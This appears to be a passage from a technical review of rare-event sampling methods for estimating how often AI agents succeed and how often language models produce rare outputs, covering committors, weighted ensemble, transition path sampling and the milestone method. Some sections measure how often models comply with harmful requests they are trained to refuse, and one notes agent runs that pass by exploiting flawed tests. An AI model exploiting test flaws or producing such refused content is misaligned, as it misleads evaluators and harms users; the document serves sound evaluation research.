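In one run on the plotting library Matplotlib, 9 of 32 continuations from step 5 succeeded. At step 6 the agent searched for a file after misjudging which part of the code contained the fault, and none of the 32 continuations from step 6 succeeded. The agent's committor fell because its context now contained the wrong diagnosis, not because of the search itself. A snapshot of the files alone would not have included that diagnosis.

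Only 17 of the 47 runs had such a sudden loss, with a single step accounting for at least half of the total. In the other 30, the committor declined over many steps. In a run on the algebra library SymPy, it was 6/8 at step 5 and gradually fell over the next 20 steps while the agent pursued a mistaken idea. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on the fitted curves, it identified the step with the largest drop in only 28% of repetitions and came within three steps of it in 47%. The general shape of a curve is therefore more reliable than the exact location of its largest drop.

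They repeated the study with a weaker model, Qwen3.5-9B, which succeeded in 34% of its runs. Across 60 failed runs and 20,720 continuations, the largest drop again came at a median of about 27% of the way through the run, and 40 of the 60 declines were gradual.

Part of the decline comes from the step budget rather than from mistakes. With the main model, the agent ran out of steps in 31% of the continuations. Shen and colleagues retested ten runs with a full 100 steps after each restart, and in four of them the largest drop moved more than three steps later. The shorter allowance is the right one for estimating the probability of completion within a fixed budget.

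### How far the restarts can be trusted

Only 70 of the 94 runs that Shen and colleagues tried to replay matched their records. In most of the others, some command printed a value that changes every time, such as a random token. The researchers dropped these runs, which is cautious when studying individual failures but could bias an estimate of completion probability, because runs that use such commands may succeed more or less often than the rest. An evaluator who takes snapshots during the original runs doesn't need to replay them and can keep them all.

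To check the restarts, Shen and colleagues compared continuations from step 0 with the original runs on five tasks and found no significant difference for any of them. But this compares eight runs with eight, so even 0 successes against 4 would not have been a significant difference. The check also doesn't cover restarts from the middle, where most of the possible errors arise.

*Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a restart can go wrong. The researchers restarted three models from 12 saved states in which an agent had failed, and tried three ways of recovering: retrying, checking the work, and replacing the agent. In 487 of the 864 attempts, the model did not follow the procedure for continuing from the saved state, and these attempts counted as failures. The recorded success rates may understate the chance of success from some of those states,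 because the original agent never had to follow this procedure.

Xu and colleagues mainly studied a different problem, which arises when researchers test whether a comparison is stable by running it twice and checking whether the same option wins both times. With one attempt per option, the two halves of the data for the model GPT-5.6 Luna agreed in 85% of comparisons. All of these agreements were ties in which every option had failed, and the selected options succeeded 1.4% of the time.

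More data does not solve this if the researchers keep only the winners. Suppose that one option succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%. In a single trial of each, the first wins outright with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and the second with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If the success rates are 20% and 10% instead, the probabilities are again 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Xu and colleagues prove that the two cases cannot be distinguished from the winners alone, however many trials are run. An evaluator therefore has to keep the success counts and record which snapshot each continuation came from.

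### Branching compared with starting again

Restarting from the middle is useful for estimating probabilities, and it might also help agents finish tasks. Graviet and Shah (2026) tested this in *Returning to Development States*, using Claude Haiku 4.5 on five tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line problems. They gave each method five tries at each task, with a budget of one million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per try.

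One method used the budget for three fresh attempts. The other made one attempt, saved snapshots of the whole machine along the way, and then started up to two new agents from the snapshots that looked most promising. Fresh attempts solved 17 of 25 and did better on all five tasks, while branching from snapshots solved 6 of 25.

Graviet and Shah found several reasons. Three fresh attempts gave three full chances to complete the task, while the branching method had to divide its budget between the first attempt and the restarts. The snapshots often contained a plausible but wrong solution, which the new agent kept editing. The new agent also received the files without the earlier conversation, so it had to work out again how the project was organised. In one case, a restarted agent used about 190,000 tokens, while a successful fresh attempt needed about 90,000.

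A separate experiment covered only first attempts that had failed. Branching rescued 67% of them on a task called extract-elf, where independent attempts had an overall success rate of 38%. On another task, regex-log, it rescued 13%. Some failed runs therefore contain useful progress, but in the main comparison this did not make up for the lost budget.

Graviet and Shah also built a task that stored the agent's progress in a database outside the project folder. From the same halfway point, with 200,000 tokens left, agents that received a snapshot of the whole machine succeeded in four of five tries. Agents that received only the changed project files, or nothing, never succeeded. Full snapshots can therefore matter, though this task was designed to depend on them. Graviet works for Daytona, the company whose snapshots they used, but the main result goes against the company's interest.

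These results don't show whether splitting gives good estimates of a completion probability. The score records whether at least one attempt succeeded, and the method keeps no weights for calculating the probability that a single attempt succeeds. The tasks were also fairly easy. If all five were equally hard, solving 17 of 25 with three attempts each would imply a success probability of about 32% per attempt, which direct simulation can measure with relatively few runs. If the probability were one in 100,000, three fresh attempts would almost always fail, and the comparison might have a different result.

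### Branching with the conversation and a hint

In SPROUT, Liu and colleagues restored the conversation together with the disk, and branching did much better. When a first attempt failed, the model read the results of the final tests, chose where to restart, and wrote the first step of the new attempt. It could create up to seven branches this way, in two rounds. On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 46.9% of tasks with a single attempt and 82.3% with SPROUT, while Kimi K3 rose from 72.3% to 98.2%. SPROUT also solved more tasks than four independent attempts did, using 32–52% as many tokens.

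The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from branching, because the independent attempts were made without the test results. Liu and colleagues say the experiments do not measure unassisted performance.

A hint like this also changes the quantity that an evaluator would be estimating. Zhao and colleagues give a formula for a related case, in which the agent takes an action drawn from successful runs instead of choosing its own. If q is the chance of success after an action, the average gain is

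gain = Var(q)/h(s)

where the variance is over the actions the agent would normally choose in state s. The formula holds because an action appears in successful runs in proportion to how often the agent takes it, multiplied by q.

Suppose that at some point the agent writes a translator 10% of the time, which gives it a 20% chance of success. Otherwise it works by hand, with a 2% chance. The committor at that point is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 3.8%. Translators account for 53% of the successes, so an agent that copies the choice from a random successful run succeeds 11.5% of the time. Copying raises the chance of finishing the task by 7.7 percentage points, but an evaluator who counted these successes would overestimate the agent's unaided chance by a factor of three.

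The customer service tests of Nakash and colleagues have a similar limitation. After each restart, their program generates three possible customer replies and uses the one least like the original. On airline tasks, adding eight branches to two complete runs per task raised the number of failures found per 100,000 tokens from 15.0 to 19.7. This method finds faults efficiently, but it overrepresents unusual replies, so the failure rate among the branches is not the agent's failure rate. To estimate that rate, the program would have to draw replies at random from the customer model or use weights to correct for the selection.

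### Choosing an order parameter for an agent

The number of passing tests, the obvious order parameter for a programming task, misses much of what Shen and colleagues measured. The largest drop in the committor usually came before the agent had edited the program, when the number of passing tests normally can't change. Agents with a good chance of success would have had the same test count as agents that had already adopted the wrong diagnosis. At step 49 of the Matplotlib run, the agent ran a test that passed, but none of the 16 continuations from there succeeded.

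Graviet and Shah used similar signals to select snapshots, ranking them partly by file edits and test activity. They describe both as imperfect measures of progress. Early versions of the ranking sometimes gave high ranks to states in which the agent had only installed a package or claimed to have finished. Tests that an agent writes for itself are especially weak evidence of progress, because they may reflect the agent's misunderstanding of the task. An evaluator can instead run the final tests on a copy of each snapshot without showing the agent the results. The number of tests passed is a better measure, but it still won't reflect a wrong diagnosis until the agent acts on it.

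The number of steps taken is always available and is useful for deciding when to resample in weighted ensemble, but it gives little information about which runs are doing well. Shen and colleagues calculated the effect of abandoning every run still unfinished at step 30 and starting again with the remaining budget. Across the failed and successful runs of the 21 tasks, expected success fell from 44% to 27%, because this rule also discards runs that would have succeeded.

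Better information makes restarting worthwhile. Shen and colleagues used the measured committors to find points in 30 of the failed runs, at step 7 on average, where a fresh start looked better than continuing. They made 240 fresh attempts within the remaining steps, and 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing.

An evaluator could also ask a language model to read the run and judge its progress. Shen and colleagues had four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, mark the first mistake in each failed run. The researchers tested 95 distinct marked steps and found no drop in the committor at 64 of them. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also each marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. Still, 16% of the loss in the committor lay within one step of the marked step, compared with 4% for a random step and 7% for the agent's first edit.

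Locating the first mistake in a run is a different task from estimating the run's chance of success. A model that is poor at locating mistakes might still tell promising runs from hopeless ones, which would be enough for an order parameter.

The measured committors could also be used to fit a learned estimate, as is done for molecules. Shen and colleagues' data would be a limited start because it comes only from failed runs, on tasks where the agent succeeds about 25–75% of the time, and each estimate holds for one model with one budget. On very hard tasks, nearly all continuations would fail, so the data would contain little information for fitting the estimate.

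## Tests on language models

Restarting is much simpler when a language model only writes text and uses no tools, because a snapshot is then just a copy of the prompt and the text so far. Researchers have tested weighted ensemble and transition path sampling in this setting. Short texts take little computation, so the researchers could also generate millions of them directly for comparison.

### Weighted ensemble on children's stories

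Liu and colleagues, who proved that weighted ensemble is unbiased for text generation, also tested it on TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on simple children's stories. They estimated how often the model continues a harmless opening with toxic text. A story counts as toxic if a separate classifier gives the finished text a toxicity score above a fixed threshold.

Each walker is an unfinished story. At several checkpoints, the program resamples the stories so that each occupied bin holds about the same number. The toxicity score of the unfinished story is the obvious order parameter, but at early checkpoints it only weakly predicts later toxicity, because a story that will turn toxic may contain nothing toxic yet.

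Liu and colleagues therefore began with the model's *hidden representation*, the list of numbers it computes internally as it processes the text. The program puts stories with similar representations in the same bin, but this does not show which bins are promising. From a chosen checkpoint onwards, it sorts the stories by toxicity score instead. This hybrid needs no training, and the change of order parameter does not bias the estimate.

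They compared it with two methods, Twisted SMC and LMTailRisk, that learn a *proposal distribution*, an altered way of generating text that produces the event more often. The program then weights each text to correct for the alteration, a technique called *importance sampling*. If the altered process produces a story 1,000 times as often as the original model, that story gets a weight of 1/1,000.

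For one opening, about 13 of 1,048,576 directly generated stories were toxic, which gives a reference probability of 0.0000124. This reference is uncertain by about 28% because there were so few toxic stories. Each method generated 14,336 stories per calculation, and the table gives the results over repeated calculations. The figures for direct simulation and the gains for the two proposal methods come from the formulas for direct simulation.

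| Method | Mean estimate (× 10⁻⁵) | Standard deviation (× 10⁻⁵) | Estimates of zero | Gain over direct simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct simulation | 1.24 | 2.94 | 84% | 1 |
| Twisted SMC | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% | 0.5 |
| LMTailRisk | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% | 0.6 |
| Weighted ensemble, random bins | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Weighted ensemble, toxicity score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
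| Weighted ensemble, best hybrid | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% | 2.16 |

The gain is the factor by which a method reduces the number of stories needed for a given precision. Liu and colleagues calculate it as p(1 − p)/(N × s²), where N is the number of walkers and s is the standard deviation across repetitions. For the best hybrid, this is 0.0000124/(14,336 × 0.00002²) = 2.16.

A gain of 2.16 is modest. The best hybrid would need about 3.7 million stories to reach a relative error of 10%, compared with 8.1 million for direct simulation. The gain was about 2,200 in the five-stage example with a probability of 0.00001, where the bins separated promising attempts from failures perfectly. The gain was smaller here probably because nothing in an unfinished story shows as clearly whether it will turn toxic.

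With the toxicity score alone, weighted ensemble needed about 2.6 times as many stories as direct simulation for the same precision, and with random bins it needed more than five times as many. With random bins, resampling adds variance without directing walkers to regions more likely to lead to the rare event.

### How much the comparison shows

In every row of the table, the standard deviation is larger than the mean. Even the best hybrid had a typical error of about 160% of the reference probability, so a single calculation with 14,336 stories could easily be off by several times.

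It did almost always produce a nonzero estimate, while direct simulation with the same number of stories would return zero 84% of the time. A nonzero estimate is useful if the evaluator only wants to know that the event is possible.

Liu and colleagues also report the error of each mean, which was 49.7% for the toxicity score alone and 4.2% for the best hybrid. These errors are too noisy to rank the methods. The score-only mean was 0.62 above the reference, which is less than its standard error over 40 repetitions (4.79/√40 = 0.76). The hybrid's standard error is about a quarter of the reference probability, so an error as small as 4.2% was lucky.

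The gains are more informative because they depend on the scatter of the estimates, but they are also rough. Liu and colleagues report 40 repetitions, but the shares of weighted ensemble estimates that were zero match 34 repetitions. With random bins, only about three calculations gave a nonzero estimate, so the gain of 0.18 depends on those few.

The table also shows only one of several hybrids. A close variant had a gain of 2.02, and another, which used a different internal layer of the model, had a gain of 1.01. The highest of several noisy gains is probably an overestimate.

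In the score-only version, 97% of the final stories were toxic, compared with 77% for the best hybrid, but the score-only estimates varied much more. This may be because the successes descended from only a few early stories. Liu and colleagues also report an *effective sample size*, which is meant to show how many successes contribute to an estimate. It was about 750 for both versions, but 750 independent successes would give a relative error of about 4%, far below the scatter in either version's estimates.

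A more useful check estimates each walker's committor from its descendants. If a walker has a weight of 0.001 and its descendants that finish as toxic stories have a total weight of 0.0002, the ratio, 0.2, is an unbiased estimate of the walker's committor. This requires no extra runs. Liu and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how much each checkpoint added to the variance. The hybrids added less variance than the score-only version at most checkpoints.

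### Larger models

Liu and colleagues then tested larger models on harmful requests that the models are trained to refuse, again defining the event by a threshold on an automatic score. They used 1,024 texts per calculation, repeated each calculation five times, and took a reference value from 10,000 texts generated by direct simulation. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on three categories of request, as mean and standard deviation in percent. The column for direct simulation shows the scatter expected from 1,024 texts.

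| Category | Direct simulation | Twisted SMC | LMTailRisk | Weighted ensemble, score only | Weighted ensemble, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59 ± 0.50 | 1.18 ± 0.54 | 1.79 ± 0.63 | 1.77 ± 0.41 | 2.23 ± 0.52 |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79 ± 0.60 | 0.79 ± 0.42 | 2.13 ± 0.72 | 2.06 ± 1.18 | 3.19 ± 0.76 |
| Illegal goods | 0.25 ± 0.16 | 0 | 0.57 ± 0.13 | 0.40 ± 0.15 | 0.31 ± 0.07 |

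The hybrid's estimates were closest to the reference in all three categories, but these events are not rare enough to need a special method. In the first two categories, its estimates varied about as much as those from direct simulation would, or slightly more. They varied clearly less only for illegal goods, the rarest event, and a standard deviation from five repetitions is very uncertain.

Resampling also did little to increase successes. In the disinformation category, 2.9% of the hybrid's final texts were successes, compared with 2.6% of direct texts. In the hate and harassment category, the hybrid's share was lower, at 2.3% compared with 3.8%.

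The score-only version fell well below the reference in the first two categories. Weighted ensemble is unbiased, so the shortfall must come from chance or from some difference between its texts and the reference texts, and five repetitions are too few to tell which.

Weighted ensemble took less time than the proposal methods because it did not have to learn a proposal first. The hybrid needs access to the model's internal numbers, which companies usually don't provide for commercial models. An evaluator without this access could sort the unfinished texts by score alone or use a separate model to measure how similar they are.

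### When the definition of success changes

The clearest advantage over the proposal methods appeared when Liu and colleagues changed the event after generating the stories. Using a different story opening, they first ran every method on an event with a probability of about 0.000044. They then lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the event's probability to about 0.00029, and made new estimates from the same stories.

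Twisted SMC and LMTailRisk were within 8% of the reference for the original event but about 60% too low for the broader one, because a process that has learned to produce extremely toxic stories rarely produces the milder ones that the broader event also includes. One hybrid had errors of 3.7% for the original event and 1.2% for the broader one, while the score-only version had errors of 0.6% and 14%.

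Weighted ensemble avoids this problem because it always continues stories with the original model.

### Transition path sampling on short stories

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, applied transition path sampling to TinyStories-8M, a smaller model from the same family. Each text had 100 tokens and followed a fixed opening about a rhinoceros. They studied how probable the model considers its own text and how hard the text is to read. For the second, they used the *automated readability index*:

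index = 4.71 × characters per word + 0.5 × words per sentence − 21.43

An index of 1 corresponds to a reader aged five or six, and an index of 14 to a university student. Text with a very high index is unwanted from a model that writes for small children, and it is harmless to study.

The program makes each new text with the forward-only shooting move, which needs no length correction here because all the texts are equally long.

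Instead of sampling only successful texts, Dorman and colleagues sampled from *tilted distributions*, in which every text remains possible but those with an extreme index are more common:

tilted probability = ordinary probability × e^(−λφ) / Z

Here φ is the index of the text, λ sets the strength of the tilt, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A negative λ favours hard texts. The program accepts a new text with probability min(1, e^(−λ(φ′ − φ))), where φ′ is the new text's index. With λ = −0.5, it always accepts a harder text and accepts a text two points easier 37% of the time.

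A chain can therefore start from any ordinary text and move gradually towards rare ones. Dorman and colleagues increased the tilt in ten steps of 40,000 moves per chain, starting each step from the last text of the previous one. They ran separate chains for hard and easy texts.

### From tilted samples to probabilities

The tilt distorts the frequencies by a known amount, so the program can correct for it. Suppose a text can only have an index of 5 or 15. With λ = −0.5, the tilt multiplies the odds of the harder text, with an index of 15, by e⁵, or about 148. If 13% of the tilted sample has an index of 15, the odds are 0.13/0.87, or about 0.15. Dividing by 148 gives about 0.001, so about 0.1% of ordinary texts have an index of 15.

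A single tilt is not enough in practice, because a strongly tilted chain contains hardly any ordinary texts to compare with. Dorman and colleagues therefore pooled the texts from all the tilts with 200,000 ordinary texts, and weighted each text x by

weight(x) = 1 / (sum over all tilts k of α_k × e^(−λ_k φ(x)) / Z_k)

where α_k is the share of the pool that comes from tilt k. The sum measures how overrepresented the text is in the pool. Each Z_k is unknown, but it equals the average of e^(−λ_k φ) over ordinary texts, which the program can calculate from the weighted pool. The weights depend on the Z_k and the Z_k depend on the weights, so the program has to find values that satisfy both sets of equations. Chemists call this the *multistate Bennett acceptance ratio* method.

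The pooling works only if neighbouring tilts produce many of the same kinds of text, because this overlap connects the rare texts to the ordinary ones. The overlapping groups of runs in the original rate calculation for transition path sampling serve the same purpose.

### How far the estimates can be checked

Dorman and colleagues compared the result with direct simulation using about the same amount of computation, around 400 million tokens for each method. This produced 4.2 million texts by direct simulation and about 8 million by transition path sampling, because each transition path sampling move rewrites only half a text on average. The reconstructed distribution extended to probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct simulation could reach. In the tails, its confidence intervals were also much narrower relative to the estimates.

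Direct simulation produced no texts in the far tails, so the estimates there have only internal checks. The program discarded the first 10% of every chain and dropped any tilt at which parallel chains disagreed too much. It calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole chains instead of single texts, because neighbouring texts in a chain resemble each other.

Dorman and colleagues also compared the final estimates with those from half as many moves. Most changed little, but some in the tails changed by almost as much as their own value. They conclude that the tail estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude and that longer chains would improve them more than adding chains would. These checks would not reveal a kind of text that every chain had failed to reach.

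The method also worked on other story openings with the same tilts. It reached further into the tails than direct simulation in every case except the low tail for one opening, where the tilts probably needed adjusting.

### What the rare stories looked like

Many of the hardest texts were hardly stories. In one, a character's name turned into the syllable "ru" repeated dozens of times. The index counts such a string as one word, so adding a 150-letter string to a text of 80 four-letter words raises the index by about 8.5 points.

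The model assigned these texts quite high probability, although its training stories contained nothing like them. Once a syllable has repeated several times, the model gives another repeat a high probability. Dorman and colleagues suggest detecting such texts during generation by counting repeated tokens, which takes little compute.

An evaluator of the rewriting task could be similarly surprised if the 200 tests had a flaw that let a useless program pass. The chains would collect runs that exploit the flaw as readily as runs that do the task properly. The evaluator could discover this by reading some of the successful runs, but not from the probability alone.

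The repetitive texts also slowed the sampling. With a strong tilt, a chain that reached one of them could rarely leave, because almost any new ending would be less extreme. Dorman and colleagues reduced the problem by capping the index at 15. They also suggest exchanging texts between chains with different tilts.

They also point out that forward-only moves rarely change the opening of a text, which is the other weakness of these moves. Some language models can fill a gap between a given beginning and ending, and such a model could propose changes to the opening while keeping the rest. This would be harder for an agent, because its later commands respond to earlier outputs from the environment.

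Tilting also needs a score that changes gradually. If the score only records success or failure, the chain has no intermediate texts to move through. For the rewriting task, an evaluator could tilt by the number of passing tests but not by the final pass-or-fail result.

### Splitting inside the model

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used adaptive multilevel splitting to estimate how often a model's most probable next token is one particular rare token when inputs are drawn at random. The model always chooses its most probable token, so only the input is random. They tested models with one, two and four layers on events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The reference values came from about 4.3 billion random inputs of each of eight kinds.

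Because a single token has no intermediate stage from which to restart, the program works with *activations*, the lists of 512 numbers from which these models calculate a score, or *logit*, for every possible token. The order parameter is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, and the event occurs when this difference reaches zero. After each round of discarding and copying, the program alters the copies with small random changes that may not lower the difference below the current threshold. Multiplying the fractions that survive each round gives the probability.

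The random moves must preserve the distribution of activations that real inputs produce, which nobody knows exactly. Parulekar and Liu fitted a simple distribution to a sample of activations, so the estimate can be wrong even with unlimited computation. They traced some severe underestimates to errors in the tails of this fit. Restarting an agent from its own arrival states does not introduce this error.

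Of the other methods tested, those that search for inputs producing the target token often found none and gave an estimate of zero. Quadratic logit decomposition, which recombines parts of different activations, never gave zero but tended to overestimate the probability, especially for the rarest events.

Which method looks best depends on how the comparison penalises errors. A common measure is the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

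q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Parulekar and Liu propose a version of the loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

When errors in both directions were penalised about equally, splitting beat or tied with quadratic logit decomposition at every model size. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition won because it tends to overestimate. The second ranking is the better guide for an evaluator who would rather raise a false alarm than miss a dangerous ability.

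### The distance from text to agents

None of these experiments involved tools, an environment or a step budget. The texts were short, and the program could restore a state perfectly by copying it, whereas an agent's state is much harder to restore.

Agent tasks would also need far more computation. Dorman and colleagues' 8 million moves would take one machine about 3,700 years if each took four hours, half the length of an attempt at the rewriting task. Liu and colleagues' 14,336 walkers would take up to 13 years per calculation, with a typical error of about 160%.

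Direct simulation gave reference probabilities for most of the events, which let the researchers see that random bins and the score alone performed poorly. An agent task with a completion probability of 0.00001 would have no such reference.

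## Milestone estimates of agent success

Evaluators of AI agents already have a simpler way to divide a rare success into likelier stages, called the *milestone method*. Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in March 2024 in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which tested abilities such as hacking and operating without human help. According to *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk by a DeepMind researcher, a yes-or-no result gives too little information about a model that fails. The researchers wanted a number they could plot over time to predict when models would start to succeed.

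They first ran the complete task several times. If no run succeeded, they turned to milestones:

1. Divide the task into milestones that the agent has to pass in a fixed order. For the rewriting task, these could be a program that compiles, then 100 passing tests, then all 200.
2. Have a person write a correct solution up to each milestone.
3. Start the agent several times from each of these prepared states, as if it had done the earlier work itself, and count how often it passes the next milestone.
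4. Multiply the fractions.

If the agent passes the three milestones in 5, 2 and 1 of ten runs, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1%. Direct simulation would need 100 complete attempts on average to produce one success. (Phuong and colleagues used a Bayesian version that also gives an interval.)

### The same product from different starting states

The milestone method closely resembles forward flux sampling.

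| | Forward flux sampling for an agent | Milestone method |
|---|---|---|
| End of each stage | An interface that every successful run crosses | A milestone that every successful run is assumed to pass |
| First factor | Fraction of attempts that reach the first interface | Fraction of attempts that pass the first milestone |
| Later factors | Fraction of trials that reach the next interface | Fraction of trials that pass the next milestone |
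| Starting states | Arrival states from the previous stage | A prepared state for each milestone |
| Estimate | Product of the fractions | Product of the fractions |

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that the product is exact if each factor is the success rate among runs that have passed all the earlier milestones. Runs started from the states in which earlier runs reached a milestone provide such rates, but runs started from a prepared state may not.

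Prepared states save attempts and time. If one attempt in 1,000 passes the first milestone, an evaluator needs about 1,000 attempts to get a single arrival state, but can test the second milestone immediately from a prepared one. The evaluator can also run all the stages at the same time.

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) prove that with N runs per milestone, the product of the milestone success rates has no more variance than a direct estimate from N complete runs. For two milestones with a 5% chance each and 100 runs per milestone, the relative error is about 62%, compared with 200% for the direct estimate. Their proof uses the simple error formula of forward flux sampling, which leaves out differences between starting states. If an evaluator starts each milestone from a single prepared state, the runs can't measure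 those differences, and the evaluator can get a narrow interval around the wrong value.

### Ten tasks and two ways of grading

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks with two to eight milestones each. Most were short sequences of programming, logic or arithmetic problems, chosen so that each step needed the previous result. GPT-3.5 attempted four of the tasks and GPT-4o the other six. The researchers did 100 complete runs of each task and 100 runs per milestone, with at most 30 messages per attempt.

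In the main comparison, each later trial continued from a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous milestone, not from a prepared state. It kept that run's conversation and remaining messages. This is forward flux sampling with milestones as interfaces.

They graded the complete runs in two ways. Strict grading required the agent to submit the right answer for every milestone, in order, and for the whole task. Outcome grading required only the right final answer. The table gives all results in percent.

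| Task | Milestones | Milestone estimate | Strict grading | Outcome grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 |
| Debugging program | 2 | 36.4 | 30 | 40 |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 17.6 | 20 | 25 |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 66.6 | 72 | 76 |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 31.7 | 38 | 48 |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 39.2 | 46 | 79 |
| Food sales | 2 | 76.9 | 73 | 95 |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 24.8 | 27 | 29 |
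| Freon volume | 2 | 55.6 | 58 | 91 |
| Double then double | 8 | 95.2 | 96 | 96 |

The milestone estimate was below the outcome rate on all ten tasks, and on seven of them the outcome rate lay outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval. Under strict grading, the outcome rate lay outside the interval on only one task (agent script).

Averaged over the tasks, the estimate was 44%, the strict rate 46% and the outcome rate 58%. The two-point gap between the estimate and the strict rate is about what chance would produce with 100 runs per task. Nearly all of the underestimate of the outcome rate therefore comes from the difference between strict and outcome grading.

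Only agent script had a low success rate, and its strict rate comes from a single success in 100 runs, which is compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 0.03% to 5%. The experiment is good evidence about bias on easy tasks but little evidence about accuracy when the true probability is one in 100,000.

Phuong and colleagues had a further fallback for milestones that the agent never passed. A human expert reads several of the model's proposed next messages, ranked by probability, and picks the first one that seems to make progress. Choosing the i-th proposal multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is at most one half. The estimate therefore falls to 0.1% or less after ten steps, even if the agent would always get those steps right on its own. On the freon task, this method gave an estimate of 0.2%, while the outcome rate was 91%.

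### Solutions that skip a milestone

Of the 1,000 complete runs, 582 ended with the right answer, but only 461 of those also satisfied the strict rule. The other 121, about a fifth of the successes, had missed a milestone, passed it out of order or failed to submit it correctly. The scavenger hunt and the freon task each account for 33 of the 121.

Højmark and colleagues attribute the low estimates mainly to solutions that don't follow the fixed sequence of milestones, and they expect the underestimate to grow with task complexity. Someone debugging a large program can often fix several faults in any order, so a fixed sequence excludes most valid solutions. For one task, Phuong and colleagues listed signing up for an outside service before installing a software package, although either could come first. Their task of creating a Bitcoin wallet suits the method better, because an agent can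 hardly generate an address before it has a wallet.

Stored arrival states do not solve this problem. The experiment used them, and its estimates were still too low because the collection omits runs that take another route.

The evaluator can instead count an attempt as crossing a threshold if it has either passed the milestone or finished the task. Suppose a task has one milestone before the final answer. Of 100 attempts, 60 pass the milestone and 30 of those finish. Of the other 40, 20 finish without passing it. The true success rate is 50%, but multiplying the milestone pass rate by the success rate after the milestone gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. Under the new definition, 80 attempts cross the threshold. Of these, 20 have already finished and 30 of the other 60 go on to finish, so the success rate after crossing is 50/80 = 62.5%, and the product is 0.8 × 0.625 = 50%.

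This works only if the evaluator lets attempts continue after a missed milestone. It also saves no computation on routes that avoid the milestones. If the agent's most likely way to succeed passes through none of them and has a probability of one in 100,000, the evaluator will almost certainly never see it.

### Stages that depend on each other

Even if every successful run passes every milestone, the chance of passing one milestone may depend on how the agent passed the previous one. Suppose that the agent uses a sound design in half of all attempts at the rewriting task, and writes code to pass one test at a time in the other half. The first milestone is 100 passing tests, and the second is all 200.

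| Route | Share of attempts | Passes first milestone | Then passes second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound design | 50% | 2% | 50% |
| Test by test | 50% | 20% | 1% |

Suppose half of an agent's runs take a sound approach, with a 2% chance of passing the first milestone and then a 50% chance of passing the second. The other half work test by test, with chances of 20% and 1%. The true completion probability is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.6%. An evaluator might instead multiply the average chance of passing the first milestone, 11%, by the pass rate for the second milestone from prepared states. Testing one state of each kind equally often gives a pass rate of 25.5% and an estimate of 2.8%, nearly five times too high. Testing only a sound state gives an estimate of 5.5%, and testing only a test-by-test state gives 0.11%.

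Arrival states give the right answer because they include sound designs in the right proportion. Only one arrival in 11 has a sound design, so the average chance at the second milestone is (0.5 + 10 × 0.01)/11 = 5.45%. Multiplying this by 11% gives 0.6%.

In this example, the route that does better at the first stage does worse at the second, so multiplying the averages gives too high a figure. If the same attempts tend to do well at both stages, the product is too low. Lin and colleagues give the general formula for two stages, where p₁ and p₂ are the average success rates and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes:

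probability of both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

When success is rare, even a weak correlation can greatly change the joint success rate. If both rates are 1%, their product is 0.01%, but a correlation of 0.1 raises the true joint rate to about 0.11%.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a hidden condition holds for a whole series of attempts with probability r, and the agent succeeds at everything if it holds and at nothing otherwise. An evaluator who tests two milestones separately measures r for each and multiplies them to get r², but the true probability of reaching both is r. For example, if the agent needs an outside service that works on only 1% of days, the estimate is 0.01% instead of 1%.

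Restarting from arrival states also solves this, provided that the snapshot includes the hidden condition. Every attempt that passed the first milestone ran on a day when the service worked, so every restart would succeed. An evaluator who restores the files but connects the agent to the live service a week later would again get an estimate of r².

### Which state the agent starts from

Starting from a prepared state can also give a misleading estimate when there is only one route. In Agent script, the task with the single success, seven of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, all with poor solutions. Trials from those seven states passed the second milestone about 1% or 2% of the time. When the researchers started from a human-written solution instead, the rate was about 60%, and the estimate for the whole task rose from 0.1% to 4.3%.

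The strict rate was 1%, based on a single success. By that rough measure, one estimate was about ten times too low and the other about four times too high. In other early experiments, human-written solutions led to both overestimates and underestimates.

A small collection of arrival states can easily miss the rare good ones, so the low estimate doesn't mean that the arrival states are biased. If one arrival in seven always passed the second milestone and the rest never did, the true probability would be 1%, but a sample of seven arrivals would have a 34% chance of including no good ones.

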